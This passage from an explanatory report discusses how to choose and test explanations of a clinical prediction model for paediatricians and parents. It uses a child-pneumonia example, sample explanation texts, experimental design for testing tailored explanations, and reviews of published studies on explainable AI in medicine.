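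VUMC also recommends measuring procalcitonin, another blood marker, if a doctor is considering antibiotics and a low result would change her mind. It advises against prescribing them when the level is below 0.25. Meyer Sauteur, however, considers neither marker useful for telling bacterial from viral pneumonia. A low procalcitonin could therefore be a reason to withhold antibiotics from a child who is otherwise doing well, but it wouldn't prove that a virus caused the pneumonia.

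Meanwhile, the designer can run the model on E, H and J, the three children with viral pneumonia. If it gives them low probabilities of bacterial pneumonia, it can distinguish them from the boy, and they are close to him only by the hospital's distance measure. If it also gives them about 70%, the paediatrician has a better reason to doubt the boy's result. Low probabilities would be only mildly reassuring, because the model was trained on these three children and may do better on them than on new ones.

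A proper test needs children who were not in the training data. The hospital could find children to whom the model gives a 65% to 80% probability of bacterial pneumonia, and count how many had it. Twenty children would be much more informative than five. If the true rate were 70%, eight or fewer of the 20 would have bacterial pneumonia only about 0.5% of the time.

The child's age is a likely source of error. *Performance of adult-trained artificial intelligence models in paediatric imaging* (Laborie, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 20 studies that applied models designed for adults to children's scans. All but two reported worse performance in children, and performance was worst in those aged two or under.

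*Lack of children in public medical imaging data* (Erdman, Heller and colleagues, 2025) shows how such an error can arise. The researchers trained models to detect enlarged hearts on adult chest X-rays, then tested them on healthy children. Among children under 11, the models wrongly found enlarged hearts more often the younger the children were. Young children's hearts are naturally larger relative to their chests, which the models hadn't learned. The boy's model uses measurements instead of scans and learned from children as well as adults, so it may not have this problem. But its attribution for age is only −4, and the hospital should check whether that adjustment is large enough.

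It should also adjust breathing rates for age and repeat the search for similar patients. This could change which children are considered similar, and therefore the figure of 2 in 5.

### The paediatrician's explanation

The paediatrician gets the three largest attributions, both counts, and a statement of what nobody has checked. She can open the children's records because she is already allowed to see them.

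> The model estimates a 72% probability that this pneumonia is bacterial rather than viral, against a baseline of 20%. The three factors that affected the estimate most were C-reactive protein of 64 mg/L (+20 points), a breathing rate of 36 (+12) and oxygen saturation of 92% (+10). Together they account for 70% of the total effect. The largest factor not listed is the duration of his fever. His age was the only factor that lowered the estimate, by 4 points. Of the ten most similar past patients of any age, seven had bacterial pneumonia, but five of those seven were adults aged 59 to 74. Of the five children, two had bacterial pneumonia (aged 7 and 8) and three had viral pneumonia (aged 4, 5 and 6). You can open their records to compare them with this patient. Five children are too few to show whether the estimate is too high, and we have not yet tested the model's accuracy in children of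 this age. The similarity search did not adjust breathing rates for age.

The last paragraph would embarrass a hospital that was already using the model, which is a good reason to run the test first and replace the warning with the result.

### The parent's explanation

The mother needs less detail about the model and more about its role in her son's care. In *The pediatric AI readiness framework*, Sezgin and Boch (2026) advise telling families, among other things, whether an AI tool contributed to a recommendation, what it is meant to do, how uncertain it is, and that clinicians can overrule it. They think a technical explanation of the model's logic is usually unnecessary and may confuse people.

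Some parents will want more than that. *What patients and caregivers want to know* describes interviews about software that draws clinical conclusions from patients' behaviour. About 60% of caregivers asked how the software reached its conclusions or wanted to be able to challenge the data. But 12 caregivers felt they didn't necessarily need to understand the algorithm, because they trusted the clinician's judgement. A short explanation with an offer to go through the rest should suit both groups.

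Schuitmaker, Reuvers and colleagues (2026), in *Parents’ Perspectives on the Use and Development of Predictive AI in Neonatology*, held focus groups with 18 Dutch parents whose babies had been in intensive care. Many wanted more certainty, but not false hope. Some also worried that doctors would follow a computer instead of listening to them, and one said parental instinct had been essential in recognising their child's pneumonia. These parents had been through something more frightening than most cases of childhood pneumonia, but there is no harm in asking the boy's mother what she has noticed.

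It is harder to decide whether to tell the parent about the five children. She should get the count, but not the children's individual records. Leaving the children out would make the explanation simpler and the estimate more convincing, but she may have to decide whether to accept antibiotics or wait, and she could reasonably choose differently if she knew that most of the similar children had a virus.

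> We used a computer program to help us work out whether bacteria or a virus caused your son's pneumonia. It put the chance of bacteria at about 7 in 10, but it can be wrong. A blood test for inflammation affected this estimate most. His fast breathing and the number of days he has had a fever also raised it, and his oxygen level raised it by a similar amount. We also looked at five children who had a similar illness. Two had a bacterial infection and three had a virus. Five children are too few to tell us whether the program is right about your son, so his doctor is checking further. His doctor will talk through the treatment with you and does not have to follow the program. We would like to hear about anything that worries you or seems unusual for him, and we can show you the full list of what the program used if you would like.

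The text gives no treatment advice because the model only estimates the cause, so the doctor should add the advice herself. NICE recommends telling parents that, once treatment starts, most children's fever and difficulty breathing should go away within three to four days, although a cough may last up to four weeks. The mother should seek further advice if her son gets worse quickly, doesn't start to improve within three days, or still has a fever while working harder to breathe, drinking less or staying unusually tired.

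## Testing the selection with its audience

The explanations for the paediatrician and the mother both describe the model fairly, but either reader could still misunderstand hers, so the hospital has to test them on real paediatricians and parents. It can start by watching a few people read the explanations, which is cheap and catches the worst misunderstandings, and then run an experiment to compare different selections.

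### Listening to ten oncologists

Anjara, Janik and colleagues (2023), in *Examining explainable clinical decision support systems with think aloud protocols*, tested a model that estimates the risk of early-stage lung cancer coming back. The software explained each estimate by showing a few "influential" patients from the training data. Ten oncologists from one hospital looked at mock-ups for two patients, one straightforward and one complex, and said aloud what they were thinking. For the straightforward patient, they saw the risk score alone before seeing the explanation.

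Most of the oncologists didn't think the score alone was enough to trust, but seven said the explanation confused or misled them, and only three understood what the influential patients were for. Some thought the software calculated the score by comparing with just the two or three patients on the screen, although both mock-ups stated that it drew on more than 1,000. Others thought the software was only repeating the medical record.

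One oncologist objected that an influential patient had had a different type of treatment and surgery, so the two cases weren't comparable. This difference would be a serious fault if the software had picked that patient for being similar, but not if it had picked them for their influence. Anjara and colleagues blur this distinction by calling the examples influential and also describing them as patients with similar clinical characteristics.

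A better label could fix some of this. If the software did choose the patients for their influence, the label could read, "The model learned from more than 1,000 patients. These two affected the estimate more than most, but the estimate does not depend on them alone." The oncologists had overlooked the number of patients when it was elsewhere on the screen, so the label should go next to the examples, and the hospital should check that people read it. The screen should also give the model's accuracy, which the mock-ups left out. It was 68% on 200 patients the model had not learned from, and a doctor would want to know that before changing a treatment.

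Other complaints were about selection. The oncologists wanted to know which facts about the patient mattered most, but the screen listed them in no useful order. One pointed out that "cardiopathy" could mean a serious heart problem or a well-controlled irregular heartbeat. A short list of features with more precise names, ranked by attribution, would help with both problems. If the software presents other patients as similar, it should choose ones with the same type of treatment and surgery. Users should also be able to hide these examples, since one oncologist saw no point in looking at two other patients.

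Several of the oncologists wanted to see how the risk would change under different treatments, which neither labels nor a better selection of patients could show them. Changing the treatment in the model's input could be misleading, because doctors choose treatments partly according to how ill a patient is.

The ten oncologists worked in the same department, and most were thinking aloud in a second language. No group saw a different kind of explanation, so we can't tell whether a list of features would have confused fewer of them. But the sessions took less than 20 minutes each and revealed needs that months of earlier discussions with clinicians had missed. A hospital could easily do the same with a few paediatricians and parents before planning a larger study.

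### Two audiences and two selections

Once the hospital has fixed the obvious problems, it can test whether each selection suits its audience. Some paediatricians see the features and past patients chosen for paediatricians, and others see those chosen for parents. Parents are also split between the two selections.

The experiment needs both audiences because one selection might be better for everyone. The table gives two sets of invented results for how often people correctly predict the model's output for a new patient.

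| | Selection for doctors | Selection for parents |
|---|---|---|
| First set: doctors | 75% | 65% |
| First set: parents | 55% | 65% |
| Second set: doctors | 75% | 65% |
| Second set: parents | 65% | 55% |

In both sets, doctors score ten points higher with the selection made for them, so someone who tested only doctors would conclude that tailoring works. But in the second set, parents also score higher with the doctors' selection, so the hospital should show it to everyone. The benefit of matching is the average score with matched selections minus the average with mismatched ones, which is 70 − 60 = 10 points in the first set and 65 − 65 = 0 in the second.

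A third group from each audience should see an untailored default, such as the three largest attributions and the three nearest patients. Without this group, we couldn't tell whether matched selections did better only because the mismatched ones were confusing. No hospital would deliberately give parents the doctors' selection, so hospitals need to know whether tailoring works better than the default.

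The selections also have to differ enough for the test to detect an effect. In the pneumonia example, the paediatrician's list and the mother's both include the blood test and fast breathing and differ only in the third feature, so an experiment using that boy's case would probably find no effect. It would be better to use patients for whom at least two of the three features differ, or for whom the two selections show different past patients.

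Everything else should stay the same, including the layout and the number of features. Parents should read "a blood test for inflammation" in every version, because otherwise the experiment would test the wording. The designer should also compare how much of the total attribution each set of lists covers. If the doctors' lists cover 70% and the parents' 50%, the doctors' lists might do better just because they leave out less.

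Testing whether matching explanations to their audience helps takes more people than comparing two explanations. If individual scores have a standard deviation of 20 points, the hospital needs about 32 people in each of the four matched and mismatched groups to have an 80% chance of detecting a ten-point benefit. For a five-point benefit, it needs about 126 in each, or roughly 250 paediatricians and 250 parents.

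Few hospitals could find that many paediatricians. The hospital could use fewer by showing each person matched selections for some patients and mismatched ones for others. This works for testing decisions about individual patients, but not for testing what people have learned about the model, because they would have learned it from both kinds of selection.

A significant result in one audience but not another doesn't show that tailoring matters, because the effects in the two audiences may not differ. In *Non-task expert physicians benefit from correct explainable AI advice when reviewing X-rays*, Gaube, Suresh and colleagues (2023) gave 222 physicians correct advice about chest X-rays, sometimes with marks showing where the problem was. The marks improved accuracy by 5.66% among physicians who were not radiologists (p = 0.042) and by 3.41% among radiologists (p = 0.120). The title mentions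 only the first group, but the reported analysis doesn't test whether the gap of just over two points could be due to chance, so the marks may have helped both groups about equally.

### Wrong predictions and separate measures

Some of the predictions in the experiment must be wrong. If they are all right, an explanation that leads people to accept any prediction will look excellent. The hospital could show each person twelve children's cases, four of them with wrong predictions. The errors should be real mistakes on children who were not in the training data, including some made with very high confidence. This error rate is probably higher than in normal use, so the hospital should report the results for right and wrong predictions separately before estimating the overall effect in the clinic.

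Participants first decide what to do without the model, then again after seeing its prediction and explanation. A doctor might choose between antibiotics, more tests and waiting, while a parent might choose between accepting the doctor's plan and asking for another check. Comparing the two answers shows how often the explanation turned a bad decision into a good one, and how often it did the reverse. Asking people to decide first may itself affect how they use the advice, so all groups should follow the same order. *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine* (Jackson, Brown and colleagues, 2026), a review of 45 studies, cites one in which clinicians did better when they saw the AI's recommendation before making their own assessment.

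To measure error detection, the hospital counts how many wrong predictions and how many correct ones people reject. It needs both counts because someone who rejects every prediction will catch every mistake.

In a **simulatability** test, people predict the model's output for new children without seeing that output or an explanation. The test should include some children the model gets wrong. Otherwise, a good doctor could score well by diagnosing the children herself, without having learned anything about the model. The hospital can also ask whether the model's estimate would go up or down if one fact changed, for example if the blood test were normal. It should ask similar questions before people see any explanations, to find out how much they could already guess.

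People rate their trust and satisfaction at the end, and the hospital reports each rating separately instead of combining it with the other measures. In *Evaluating the effectiveness of explanations for recommender systems*, Tintarev and Masthoff (2012) list seven aims for explanations, including trust, satisfaction, persuasion and helping people make good decisions. They warn that these aims can conflict, so evaluators have to state which one they are measuring.

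An explanation can be useful without making people more satisfied. Alam and Mueller (2021), in *Examining the effect of explanation on satisfaction and trust*, asked 80 students to play patients with stomach problems over six simulated weeks. A mock AI first diagnosed irritable bowel syndrome, then changed the diagnosis to coeliac disease. One group learned at the start how the system worked and that its first diagnosis might be wrong. They were no more satisfied during the six weeks than people who got no explanation, but at the end they were more likely to report understanding why the diagnosis had changed. Because they were judging their own understanding, the hospital should test simulatability too.

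People can also like an explanation that harms their performance. In one study reviewed by Jackson and colleagues, the experts who found the explanations useful performed worse.

The hospital should decide what it will do about each possible result before it runs the experiment:

| Result | What it would mean |
|---|---|
| Matched selections beat both the mismatched ones and the default | Tailoring helps, so the hospital should keep it |
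| The same selection does best with both audiences | Everyone should get that selection |
| People predict the model better but make no better decisions | They understand the model, but this doesn't help them with patients |
| People catch more errors but predict the model no better | The selection helps them judge the case rather than understand the model |
| People accept more of both right and wrong predictions | The selection makes the model more persuasive |
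| Only trust or satisfaction rises | People like the selection, but it has no proven benefit |

The third result might be good enough for an engineer, who wants to know how the model works, but it would disappoint a doctor. The fourth is what one might expect from the filter that greyed out misleading words in film reviews. It could still be very useful in a clinic.

If the results don't differ, the selections may have been too similar or the experiment too small. If the experiment was large enough to detect any benefit worth having, the hospital should use the default selection, which takes less work and needs no information about the reader.

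### Examples and features in a strep-throat test

In *Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening*, Gomez, Smith and colleagues (2024) measured several of these things in an experiment with 121 clinicians who treat patients remotely. Each clinician read short descriptions of patients with sore throats, looked at photographs of their throats, and judged whether each patient had strep throat, a bacterial infection. For four of the patients, two with strep throat and two without, a mock AI system also gave an answer.

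The researchers randomly assigned clinicians to one of three kinds of support. One group saw photographs of four other cases, two similar ones with the same answer from the AI and two with the opposite answer. Another saw a bar chart showing how much four features, such as pus and redness, had contributed to the answer. The third saw figures for the AI's accuracy.

In the table, sensitivity is the share of infected patients whom clinicians correctly identified, and specificity is the same for uninfected patients.

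| Measure | Examples | Features | Accuracy figures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 0.62 | 0.60 | 0.62 |
| Specificity | 0.90 | 0.65 | 0.77 |
| Agreement with the AI | 0.76 | 0.63 | 0.69 |
| Share of uninfected patients referred for a test | 0.40 | 0.51 | 0.45 |
| Trust (1 to 7) | 4.82 | 4.62 | 4.65 |
| Reported understanding (1 to 7) | 4.82 | 4.97 | 4.68 |

Clinicians who saw examples had significantly higher specificity and agreement with the AI than those who saw features. These two results are almost the same finding. The AI was always right, so agreeing with it meant being right, and agreement is the average of sensitivity and specificity. Nearly all of the difference comes from two uninfected patients, whom clinicians wrongly diagnosed in about 9 of 86 judgements with examples and 27 of 78 with features. That difference is large, but it could depend on how well the example photographs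 happened to suit those two throats.

The researchers picked the similar photographs by hand, based on how the throats looked, and decided the AI's answers themselves. The mock-up had no working model behind it, so the study can't show whether examples help people understand a model. The clinicians may simply have compared the photographs and made their own diagnosis. That would be useful in a clinic, but real software might not find such good matches.

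The study also can't show whether examples cause over-reliance, because the AI's answers were all correct and a clinician who accepted them without thinking would have got a perfect score. There is weak evidence, from only two infected patients, that examples did more than make clinicians compliant. If that had been their only effect, clinicians should also have agreed more often when the AI diagnosed strep throat, but sensitivity was almost the same with examples as with features. The obvious next step is to repeat the experiment with some wrong answers.

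The study also does not test whether matching the selection to its audience helps. Gomez and colleagues randomly assigned each clinician one kind of explanation, and nobody saw a selection made for a different audience. Examples may suit clinicians because clinicians are used to comparing patients, or examples may work equally well for parents.

The study does show why it is worth measuring several outcomes. Trust and reported understanding did not differ significantly among the three groups, so a survey of opinions would not have detected the difference in diagnosis. The share of uninfected patients whom clinicians referred for a test did not differ significantly either. Better diagnoses therefore didn't clearly save patients a trip to the clinic, which is a main reason for treating them remotely.

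The study's title refers to a different comparison. Before using the AI, clinicians judged four other patients with the help of the Modified Centor Score, a standard checklist for strep throat, and identified only 10% of the infected ones. But the checklist gave even those patients a probability of 11–17%, so answering "no" was reasonable. The AI instead gave a definite "positive", which probably contributed more to the improvement than any of the explanations did.

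### Does tailoring help?

Most experiments on tailoring have had discouraging results, but few directly tested the choice of content. For example, I-CEE's human study had no group that saw content chosen for a different audience.

Expertise is the obvious trait to tailor to, and the studies reviewed by Jackson and colleagues examined it most often. Nine studies found that AI help improved the performance of experts and non-experts by similar amounts, six found that non-experts gained more, and two found that experts gained more. Jackson and colleagues suggest that the benefit depends on how good a clinician already is compared with the AI. An expert who is usually right has little to gain from the AI's advice and may perform worse by following it.

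A hospital can learn something from this about who needs help, but little about what to put in an explanation. If experts and non-experts get the same explanation, comparing the two groups can't show whether each would do better with a different one. The most relevant result in the review comes from a single study, in which explanations of uncertain AI advice helped experts but not non-experts. Of 13 studies that measured performance, five found that explanations improved it, six found no effect, and two found that they made it worse. In three studies, explanations made wrong advice more harmful.

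In *How Best to Explain Machine Learning Models to Clinicians*, 39 nurses and physicians saw explanations for five synthetic patients at high risk of getting worse. Physicians rated explanations as more important after using them, while nurses' ratings didn't change. The study suggests that nurses may find explanations less useful because their work follows set protocols more closely, and it recommends designing explanations for specific clinical roles.

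Participants' roles had no significant effect on how much the explanations increased trust, or on how much people changed their ranking of the patient's most important features. The study may have been too small to detect such an effect. It also didn't measure whether clinicians made better decisions, and it included no example-based explanations. The clearest result for a designer is that 30 of the 39 participants preferred to see only the few most important features.

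Members of the public seem to want fuller explanations. Ahn, Alikhani and colleagues (2025), in *Human-centered explanation does not fit all*, asked 698 people in the US to imagine receiving a decision from an AI system, such as a refused loan or a medical diagnosis, and to rank six styles of explanation. Overall, the highest-ranked style was the one that gave all the causes, although people found it harder to pick out the important information. This doesn't show that parents should get longer lists than doctors, because the clinicians' model used 55 features, recorded at many points in time, while the public read short written scenarios in which a complete explanation was probably still quite short.

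The situation affected people's preferences. Those who imagined being refused a loan preferred to read what would have got them the loan, or how they differed from someone who got one. This supports fitting explanations to their purpose. The links with personal traits were weaker. For example, people with a more rational decision-making style reported slightly more motivation to look into the decision (a standardised coefficient of 0.07, where 0 means no link).

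In their written comments, 17 people liked comparisons with typical or similar people, 14 disliked being compared with others, and 13 disliked comparisons of any kind. Some parents may therefore not want to see other children's cases, so the hospital could let them choose.

The comments also show the danger of tailoring explanations to preferences. People liked explanations that mentioned features they already considered important, such as income for a loan, and many objected to features like age and gender. A designer who followed these preferences would hide the same kind of feature that was hidden in the bail experiment. Ahn and colleagues measured only what people thought of the explanations, and acknowledge that this may not reflect how well people understood them.

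Earlier research had suggested personalising explanations by gender, age, previous experience and personality. *User Characteristics in Explainable AI* (2024) examined how user characteristics affect the way people interact with explanations, and its findings cast doubt on this kind of personalisation. It suggests that researchers may keep returning to such traits partly because they are easy to collect and because earlier papers used them. This is a good argument against asking parents to fill in a personality questionnaire, but a weaker one against asking whether they know what a blood marker measures, because that knowledge is directly related to what the explanation contains.

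Tintarev and Masthoff (2008), in *The Effectiveness of Personalized Movie Explanations*, found that personalised explanations were not significantly more effective than non-personalised or baseline ones. Films should be an easier case for personalisation, since people's tastes are directly relevant to what they should watch, but all three kinds of explanation did surprisingly well, so there may have been little room for improvement. Their later paper looks at the trade-off between helping people choose well and satisfying them. A hospital faces the same trade-off if parents enjoy a tailored explanation but make no better decisions with it.

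These studies suggest that the labels "doctor" and "parent" may be too broad. Choosing content for an audience may still help, since most of the studies didn't test it and instead varied the style of the explanation or compared people who saw the same one. The hospital can check the labels in its own experiment by asking participants beforehand which features they understand and why they want an explanation. If knowledge matters more than role, parents who already understand the blood marker should do about as well with the doctors' selection as with the parents' selection. If they do, the hospital could replace the two labels with a few questions about what each reader knows.
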